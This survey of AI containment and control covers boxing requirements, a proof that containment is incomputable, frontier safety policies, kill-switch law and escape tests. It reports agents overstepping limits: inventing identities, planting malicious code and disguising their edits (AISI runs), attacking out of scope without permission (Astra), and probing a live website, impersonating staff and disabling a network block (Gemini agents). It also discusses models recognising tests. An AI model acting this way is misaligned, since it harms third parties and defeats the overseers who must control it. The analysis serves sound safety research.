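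A suitable container, in their account, would block every unintended channel in or out, keep the system from altering the logs that developers rely on, and let developers repeat a run exactly to study a strange result. Tripwires would halt the system if it left its permitted area, and the system should be unable to remove them or inspect them in detail. Developers should be able to restore the hardware to its original state after each test, and experiments running side by side should be unable to communicate. An air gap meets only some of these requirements, because it reduces the number of channels but does not protect the test data or the hardware.

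No software available in 2016 met all six requirements. Babcock and colleagues believed developers could build a good container by layering existing tools and adding a few new ones. They wanted the container to stay secure even if some of its parts had flaws, and even if the system was much more intelligent than expected. They also warned that people are a security risk. They advised developers to stop holding two-way conversations with an untrusted system beyond some level of intelligence, and to handle even its log files with great care beyond a higher level.

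The paper sorts containment measures by how much they burden developers. Light measures, such as an off-switch within easy reach, take about as much effort as adopting a software library. Medium measures noticeably reduce performance or slow development. Heavy measures severely limit the system's usefulness, as Yampolskiy's restricted answers would. Earlier theorists had concentrated on heavy measures, which sometimes come with mathematical guarantees, but a company in a competitive market is unlikely to adopt them. According to the 2016 paper, research needed only light containment at the time, and many decades might pass before a worrying system existed. OpenAI's current monitoring and isolation take up computing power and research time, so they are at least medium on this scale.

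### A proof that no general test for harm exists

Alfonseca and colleagues set out to prove that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether running it would be harmless. With such a procedure, developers could check a system's program in advance and run it only if it was harmless, which might make all these proposals seem unnecessary. The argument relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever finish. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in 1936 and 1937 that no procedure can solve this problem in every case.

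The proof of that older result starts by assuming that such a procedure exists. Someone could then use it to write a contrary program that reads the text of any program and determines whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. If it would, the contrary program runs forever, and if not, it stops. When given its own text, the contrary program would therefore finish exactly when it does not finish, which is impossible, so the procedure cannot exist.

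Alfonseca and colleagues build on this as follows.

1. Suppose that someone has a perfect test for harm, Harm(R, D). It takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation from the outside world, so running it harms nobody.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, once T has finished, carries out an action that certainly harms people.
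4. If T finishes, HaltHarm goes on to do harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets to the harmful action. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T finishes.
5. Apply the perfect test to HaltHarm. Its verdict reveals whether T finishes, and this works for every T and every I.
6. The perfect test for harm would therefore solve the halting problem. Since no procedure can do that, no perfect test for harm can exist.

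The paper extends its argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program that any computer can run, and must be able to harm people. Checking the machine would then require checking arbitrary programs, so the paper concludes that "the containment problem is incomputable". It adds that recognising superintelligence faces a similar obstacle, because no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is superintelligent.

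### What the proof leaves open

The proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* is valid, but it establishes less than the title claims. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made the main objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The core of the result goes back to Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 and concerns procedures that must work for every program, whereas engineers need to know about the particular program in front of them. People can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers have proved that particular operating systems work as specified.

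CSER also questioned the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation, given enough time, but nobody concludes that people are unpredictable in principle. Designers could build a highly capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This reply has weakened more than CSER's others, because developers now routinely give agents a command line and let them write and run code. Developers could still impose the restriction, but it would make these agents much less useful.

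The paper's definition of containment also limits the result. It requires a control strategy to stop the system when it would do harm and let it run when it would not, and the proof depends on the second requirement. Suppose a developer uses a checker that approves a program only if it finds a proof of safety within one hour, and refuses everything else. If the checker's definition of harm is correct, it will never approve a harmful program, but it will refuse many harmless ones. The theorem doesn't rule out such a checker, or even one that refuses every program, which would be safe but useless. It rules out only a checker that always finishes, never approves a harmful program and never refuses a harmless one.

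Lampson's kind of confinement falls outside the result for a different reason. A developer who removes a network connection only has to be right that his own equipment is disconnected, which is usually much easier than predicting what the program would have done with the connection.

Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle an observer can always determine whether a deterministic program on an isolated machine will halt. The observer runs the program until it stops or returns to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat forever. This is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

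The proof assumes away the hardest practical problem by supposing that someone can write down precisely what counts as harm. According to the paper, a test for harm would also have to simulate the program and predict its consequences. For an AI that talks to people and acts on the internet, that means predicting how the world will respond, which nobody can do even for programs that certainly halt. CSER acknowledged this, noting that complex programs can have unintended consequences in practice even if they are predictable in principle.

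Alfonseca and colleagues concede that engineers handle unsolvable problems by accepting approximate answers. At best, they write, a test for harm would have an arbitrarily small error rate, but never zero. People already run billions of programs without proof that they are safe, and with good reason, but Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, because an error rate measured on ordinary programs is weak evidence of how often a checker would fail on a system that can search for the cases the checker gets wrong.

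### The case for imperfect containment

The proof concerns every possible program, and the arguments about persuasion concern a mind far superior to its keepers, so neither shows that containment is useless against the systems developers have now. A container only has to hold against one system for as long as that system is in use. If the container holds, developers can study the system and improve both before they build the next one.

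Suppose, for illustration, that a serious escape has a 2% chance of happening each month without containment and a 0.2% chance with it. Over two years, containment lowers the chance of at least one serious escape from about 38% to under 5%. After 20 years under the same conditions, the chance with containment rises to about 38%. A barrier that makes escape ten times rarer therefore gives the developer roughly ten times as long before the same total risk builds up, or less if systems improve faster than the barriers do.

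Containment can also help developers detect problems. Babcock and colleagues want detectors in the outer layers, so that a system that breaks through an inner layer triggers an alarm before it can go further. Developers would learn from a failed attempt that the inner layer has a flaw and that the system was inclined to exploit it. A detected escape attempt is strong evidence of a problem, even though good behaviour in a box is only weak evidence of good aims, as the treacherous turn implies.

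The risk of detection might also deter some systems from trying to escape. A system that has modest aims and expects tolerable treatment if it cooperates has little reason to risk shutdown for a small chance of escape. The opposing view is that even a 1% chance is worth taking if every alternative is worse, and people have tried to escape from prison camps at similar odds. Deterrence therefore depends partly on what the system wants, and its developers are unsure of that.

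The case for imperfect containment is strong as long as systems remain weaker than their containers and developers use the time they gain. The first condition already looks fragile after OpenAI's break-out tests of September 2026, even allowing for the help the agents had. Developers may also fail to notice when that condition stops holding. Babcock and colleagues warned that the first system with human-level general intelligence might emerge unexpectedly from a design meant for a narrower range of tasks. Developers would then be running it with only the safeguards they thought the narrower system needed.

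## What developers promise in writing, and how outsiders grade it

To avoid being surprised by a more capable system, developers decide in advance which abilities would call for stronger safeguards and publish these decisions in frontier safety policies. In a policy, the developer names a danger, such as a model helping people attack computer networks. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it promises to add safeguards or stop. The developer tests its models to see whether any of them has crossed the threshold.

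METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares several such policies. The policies call for testing models during training and both before and after release, and they set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are inadequate. Testers have to bring out everything a model can do, because a low score may only mean that the model had poor tools or did not use its full abilities.

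OpenAI applied a threshold in this way to Astra, a model it released in September 2026. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have reached "Critical", the higher of two danger levels in its policy. It then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the finding. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI made its first determination more than three weeks after the July intrusion, too late for the threshold to help with it.

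Thresholds also need a margin, because models improve between tests. Suppose some dangerous ability doubles every four months and the developer tests for it every six months. The ability could grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, before the next test. The developer would therefore have to act when a model reaches about a third of the dangerous level, or earlier if progress comes in jumps.

### Loss of control in three companies' policies

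Capability thresholds work better for misuse than for loss of control. If a criminal might use a model to attack a power grid, the criminal supplies the intention, so the developer only has to find out whether the model has the skill. Loss of control also depends on what the model is inclined to do and what its surroundings allow, which capability tests don't measure.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the framework's two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". A model at "High" could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at "Critical" could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. Self-replication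 and acting alone for long periods, two abilities closely connected with loss of control, are only "research categories", which OpenAI studies but has set no thresholds for. A model that became very good at either would trigger no fixed response unless it also crossed a threshold for one of the three tracked abilities.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with Californian and European rules in mind. The framework makes loss of control one of four categories of risk and includes procedures for investigating serious incidents and reporting them to outsiders. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to revise that framework to cover training as well as deployment.

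In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework included thresholds for loss of control, based on a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around oversight. At the first level, the model could evade basic oversight, and DeepMind suggested automated monitoring of its written reasoning. At the second, the model could undermine human control even under such monitoring, and DeepMind said the remedy needed further research. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the procedure that follows an alert, in which bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. DeepMind thus committed to having a plan approved, but it could leave much of the plan's content undecided until the alert.

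Anthropic's 2025 policy came closer to addressing the model's aims. According to the same comparison, the company had to make "an affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. It therefore had to show that the danger was acceptably low even if no test had found a problem. High-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps choose its directors.

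### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that promise.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them. Otherwise Anthropic might fall behind, which it believes would be bad for safety. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

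The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had pushed for the change for about a year, partly because he felt some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

The blogger thezvi, who follows the AI companies closely, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Some of them now give no weight to any developer's safety promises. He described the main change as the end of Anthropic's commitment not to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first".

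The critics are right about the pledge's value as a constraint. A promise to pause matters most when a developer has a lot to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it thought it would lose too much by keeping it. But GovAI notes that Anthropic is not lowering any of its existing protections, although it now presents some future ones, such as a demanding security standard for model weights, as recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic can also still choose to pause. It later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it described as unrelated to any security incident.

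In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals. In April 2026, it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. It also replaced its goal of launching several ambitious research projects, which it had met, with more detailed goals for those projects. Version 3.4, effective from 8 July, keeps the reports, the roadmap and an appendix on competitors.

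OpenAI also lets its rivals' behaviour affect its requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new framework the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if another company had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously promised to release nothing above "medium" risk. Before making this adjustment, OpenAI would confirm that the overall danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

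Shared thresholds would remove much of the need for such exceptions. In a proposal reported at the start of December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a limit. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded human understanding. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that it could still monitor its models. OpenAI finds this harder as its models improve.

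They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the correct next words in a text, its perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

Perplexity is a single number developers can track during training, but it measures danger only indirectly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

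### Making the case for a training run

A safety case addresses the whole system, not just one ability. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to development as well as deployment, and takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk.

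In a safety case, a developer states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For a training run, the main claim might be that the run will not cause unacceptable harm outside the company. The developer could support it by arguing that the model is unlikely to try anything harmful, that the barriers would hold if it did, and that staff would stop it in time if the barriers failed. A reader can then find the weakest step in the argument, which is difficult to do from test results alone.

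OpenAI published guidelines for such arguments on 29 September 2026 under the title *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the technical measures. The table groups these measures by the claim they would support and adds one way each claim could fail.

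| Claim | Evidence or safeguard | A way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to try to cause harm | Reviews of training data, graders that penalise cheating, alignment tests | The model recognises the tests and behaves better in them |
| The barriers would hold if it tried | Repeated attacks on the sandbox, the network and every service the model can reach | A later version of the model finds a flaw that the attackers missed |
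| Staff would stop it in time | Live monitoring, records nobody can alter, alerts that pause the run automatically | The model hides its reasoning or acts faster than the alert |

In its guidelines, OpenAI partly addresses the first kind of failure by recommending that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which that would block the run. It also advises against showing a model's step-by-step reasoning to the automated graders that score its work. A grader that rewarded innocent-looking reasoning would teach the model to write it regardless of how the model then acted, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

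The monitoring should have high recall, meaning it should catch nearly all real cases even if that means more false alarms. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the monitor flags 99% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would receive 99 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones. This is a good reason to put automated reviewers between the first detectors and staff, as OpenAI does.

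The guidelines also require the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist to approve a run before it starts, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Staff should record their dissents and hold "pre-mortems", in which they imagine the run has gone wrong and work out why. The company should be able to pause a run or return to an earlier version of the model, and should investigate incidents and disclose the results.

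OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. An aircraft engineer can rely on long experience with similar wings and engines, but a developer training a more capable model has less reason to expect its predecessor's record to carry over.

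thezvi thought the guidelines would put OpenAI miles ahead of present practice if it fully followed them, though they would still fall short of a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried that they rely on listing risks, which leaves out any risk that nobody has thought of. He also wanted the company to count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even if a barrier stopped it or the model gave up. That is a valuable addition, as even a failed attempt is a warning. And he wanted the board and members of the technical staff to be able to veto a run, because the listed approvers all sit at one level of management.

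Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objected that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He would allow the training only if the company could guarantee that it would not interfere with other businesses or public infrastructure, and he considers any difficulty in giving that guarantee the laboratory's problem. Taken literally, his standard would probably stop most training with tools, because no developer can guarantee that a barrier has no unknown flaw. thezvi would accept some interference if OpenAI could pay for the damage and did so, but he treats potentially unlimited damage differently. This is a better standard, although a developer may not know in advance which kind of damage it is risking.

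By November, OpenAI was introducing a safety-case process that requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. The company expects this to slow its releases.

### Grades and the evidence behind them

Outsiders have to judge these promises mostly from what the companies publish. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, runs the best-known grading scheme, the AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts gives each company letter grades after reading its public documents and answers to a questionnaire. The summer 2025 edition used 33 indicators in six areas. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for existential safety, the area that covers plans for controlling AI systems as capable as people.

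The low grades for existential safety are informative, because a company with a convincing plan for controlling advanced AI systems would have good reason to publish it. High grades for written commitments are less reliable, because the panel can establish that a policy exists and is clear, but not whether engineers follow it. A company that has strong controls but discloses little may also score worse than one with weak controls and a good policy team. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge is another reason for caution, since any grade that had rewarded the pledge would have immediately become outdated.

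Outside reviewers get better evidence from access to a developer's systems than from reading its policies. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring because the company let them examine its internal system. Those weaknesses would have been very hard to find from its published policies. But the company decides how much access to give, and a pilot review covers one company over a short period.

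Graders also need to know about failures. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI introduced rules for disclosing misaligned behaviour and disclosed six cases. Any employee may flag a suspected incident. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, the company will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but larger investigations can take longer.

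These rules filled a gap, because OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after other people made them public, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases were not a comprehensive account and did not show how often such behaviour occurs. Outsiders therefore cannot use the number of disclosures to compare companies, and a developer that looks hard for misbehaviour and reports it honestly may appear more dangerous than one that does neither.

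Staffing affects whether a company can keep its promises, but policies reveal little about staffing. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that repeated reorganisations have frustrated OpenAI's employees. The article also gives an argument for spreading the work around, which is that colleagues can end up filing warnings with a central risk team instead of acting on them. Both effects are plausible, and an outsider can't tell which is stronger without knowing who can now stop a release.

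### Legal duties

California has turned part of this voluntary practice into law. The main duties in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, apply to developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, which must address the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. A developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. However, because each developer writes its own framework, it can make compliance easier by keeping its commitments vague.

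SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it kills or injures somebody, so the July intrusion would not qualify, as nobody is known to have been hurt. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents in July hid their cheating, so a regulator could argue that this provision applied, but the developer could dispute the degree of risk.

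New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The shorter deadline matters for loss of control because an agent that is still running can do a lot in 15 days.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI names the danger more directly. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those with the most capable models must assess four risks, including loss of control, which the code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition is close to the UN panel's and does not require anyone to have been hurt. Signatories must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company, within five days. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same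 four risk categories as the code, so the European rules have at least affected how the company organises its commitments.

### Emergency plans

Reporting duties apply only after something has gone wrong, and they do not stop the system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July, ten days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. Lieu, a Democrat, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican.

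Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security would consult other officials and then order the company to act, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The bill would not give the government a switch of its own. Possible grounds for an order include a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitors, gains unauthorised access to its own weights or pursues a goal its developer never intended. Unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also qualify.

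The order would have to be proportionate. Officials could first tell the company to limit access, reduce computing power or disable one ability, and order a full shutdown only if the danger required it. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records for investigators, and might have to move customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Moving customers could matter a great deal, because officials will hesitate to shut down a model that hospitals or banks depend on. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) puts the fines at up to $2 million a day for violations in general and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

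Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, told Reason that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against an intrusion. He also feared that companies would treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing on safety. The July timeline supports his first objection, because OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until six days after the intrusion ended, and an official would have had nothing to act on before then. His second objection is weaker here, because the bill requires companies to be able to shut systems down and leaves them free to compete on preventing emergencies.

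The bill's coverage may be a bigger problem. It would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, are offered to outside users, and earn the company at least $500 million a year. A model still in training has no outside users and earns nothing, so the bill might not cover training, the stage at which OpenAI's breach of 20 September happened, unless regulators treated the model as part of a product already on sale.

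Some officials have turned to the courts instead. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved OpenAI's safeguards. The commentator thezvi was unsure whether the lawsuit had merit, and others doubted that it would survive a free-speech defence.

Developers can prepare a faster response themselves. OpenAI's Control Room system can stop further output from its models within 35 seconds of an order. The company built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include an off-switch in an experiment. In the September breach, up to 18 minutes passed before a person began reviewing the alert. If Control Room had existed then and the reviewer had given the order at once, the shutdown would have taken only about 3% of the total time, so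 faster detection and decisions would save more time than a faster switch.

Control Room cannot stop a copy of a model on rented computers elsewhere. Responders would need the companies that own those computers to find the copy and cut it off. Gruetzemacher's emergency plan includes this step, but orders under the Kill Switch Act would go to the company operating the AI. The bill probably wouldn't cover a cloud provider unknowingly hosting a stolen copy, so responders would need its voluntary cooperation or other legal powers.

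## Tests of whether models stay within their limits

Researchers distinguish between a model's capability, which is what it can do, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to copy itself to somebody else's computers but not do so unasked. To measure capability, researchers tell the model to cross a boundary and see whether it succeeds. To measure propensity, they give it some other task in a setting where it could cross the boundary and see whether it does.

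Developers need to measure both whether a model can escape and whether it tries to. Further training may lead a model that has the skills to escape but has never tried to start trying, and one that keeps trying and failing could become dangerous as its skills improve.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether the agents that AI companies use internally had the means, motive and opportunity to run without permission. Means refers to an agent's capability and motive to its propensity, while opportunity depends on the barriers around it, which developers test by attacking them. An agent needs all three, so a developer could rule out the danger by showing convincingly that one was missing. This used to be fairly easy because models lacked the capability. As models improve, developers have to rely more on evidence about motive, the hardest of the three to measure.

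### Whether a model could copy itself

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tracked how well these models can replicate themselves. Its testers split replication into steps, such as obtaining computing power and copying the model's weights to a new machine, and ask the model to carry them out in controlled settings. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025.

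A model with a 60% chance of completing each step would escape less often than that, because an escape takes several steps. Suppose it takes four, and the model has the same chance of success at each. At 5% per step, it would complete all four about once in 160,000 attempts (0.05⁴), and at 60%, about once in eight (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). Making each step 12 times more likely to succeed makes an escape about 20,000 times more likely, so this kind of danger can go from negligible to serious quite suddenly.

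In practice, a single very hard step, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computing, can keep the overall chance of success low. The tests also favour the model, because the testers ask for each step and nobody tries to stop it. But the figures predate the models of 2026, which would probably score higher.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, AISI found some of the clearest evidence on propensity by accident while comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a way in and retrieve protected data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

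Most of the actions were part of one long effort by the Mythos 5 agent that invented identities to get malicious code into a public software project. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had seen no clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

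AISI had given the agents open internet access for downloading tools, so they did not have to break out of anything to reach it. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. OpenAI points out that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. Faulty prompts are only part of the explanation, because in some runs an agent overstepped even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

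AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. It had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the runs. The extent and severity of the agents' behaviour surprised AISI, even though its job is to discover dangerous behaviour.

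### What small numbers can rule out

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. If every run were an independent trial, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 4% to 15%. But the 8% figure averages seven models that behaved very differently. Both of Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs must be Mythos 5's.

| Models | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
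| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

The uncertainty is greater than these intervals suggest, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts and materials. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had.

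Even if all 122 runs had gone as intended, the testers could not have confidently ruled out that the model oversteps in 2.5% of runs. A model with that rate would still produce 122 clean runs about one time in 20 (0.975¹²² ≈ 0.046), and it would overstep about 250 times in 10,000 runs.

If a model stays within its limits in all n test runs, the true rate of overstepping could still be as high as about 3/n. To show with the same confidence that a model oversteps less than once in 10,000 runs, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a violation. This is feasible for short tasks with automated scoring, but hardly for long tasks whose records experts have to read.

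### A better-behaved model that attacks more often

AISI also tested Astra before its release, with the classifiers off but this time entirely in simulation. In September 2026 it reported that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people will install, and nobody had asked either model to do this. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, reports that outside testers also found that Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then carried on without getting it.

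OpenAI nevertheless considers Astra better aligned than Sol. When it simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, Astra was flagged about half as often as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. Socket objected that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, which count against this view.

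Both sets of results could be right. Astra may be more careful than Sol in everyday work but less careful when it has a difficult hacking task and a forbidden shortcut. AISI's figure also counts completed attacks, so it depends on a model's skill as well as its willingness to attack. If both models attempted the attack in 30% of runs, but Astra nearly always succeeded and Sol succeeded about one time in five, they would complete it in roughly 29% and 6% of runs, close to what AISI reported.

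A real attack would do the same harm under either explanation, but developers should care which is correct. If Astra is more inclined to overstep, its training needs to change. If it is only more skilled, Sol was just as inclined to overstep, and its failures hid how serious that was. Testers could tell these cases apart by reporting attempts and successes separately.

### An impossible task

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, tested whether agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon would take unauthorised actions when faced with an impossible task, even with the model's built-in safeguards switched on. It told the agents to get the official answers to ten FrontierMath problems that did not exist. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to test models. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon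 possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that there were 80 agents and that they had access to Epoch's website. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports that the company also repeatedly instructed the agents never to stop or give up.

On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the live site for administrators' passwords and private evaluation records. Epoch noticed and set up a decoy for the agents to query and a hotline for messaging its staff. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that in three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages, in some of which they posed as real Epoch employees. Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

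The two organisations agreed to continue on a local copy of the site. On 23 October, some agents worked out that they were on a copy and went back to the real site. Trajectory Labs tightened its restrictions several times, but each time an agent still reached the site or its public pages. From 26 October, Epoch consented to further tests with internet access. In other runs, Trajectory Labs cut off the network completely and gave the agents a mock control that appeared to block their connection. The agents disabled it in all three complete runs. Trajectory Labs suspended the tests on 2 November.

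Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events that month and states that nobody accessed private data. Epoch has not independently confirmed which models took part, so the identification of Gemini depends on Trajectory Labs' statement.

The request counts are less informative than they look, because one persistent agent can send thousands. Three successes in three runs is striking, but compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%. The prompt is a bigger problem. Repeatedly telling an agent never to give up pushes it towards the behaviour under study, even without any instruction to hack or impersonate anyone. Running the same agents on solvable problems, without being told to never give up, would show how much the prompt contributed.

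IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控* reports that Trajectory Labs acknowledged two failings. It had begun the test without Epoch's consent, and it had relied too much on the model's built-in safeguards without adding its own. Although the company was looking for rule-breaking, it left another organisation's live website within the agents' reach. It now recommends full isolation for every misalignment test, even when the model is already on public sale and the task doesn't involve hacking.

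### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change its behaviour. A model may notice an implausible company name, an overly convenient temptation, or wording that resembles tests described in its training data. Training has often rewarded good conduct in such situations, so the model may behave well there and less well elsewhere. This can happen without any intent to deceive, although a system that behaves well only until it can successfully act against its developers, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, would have a strong reason to look for these clues.

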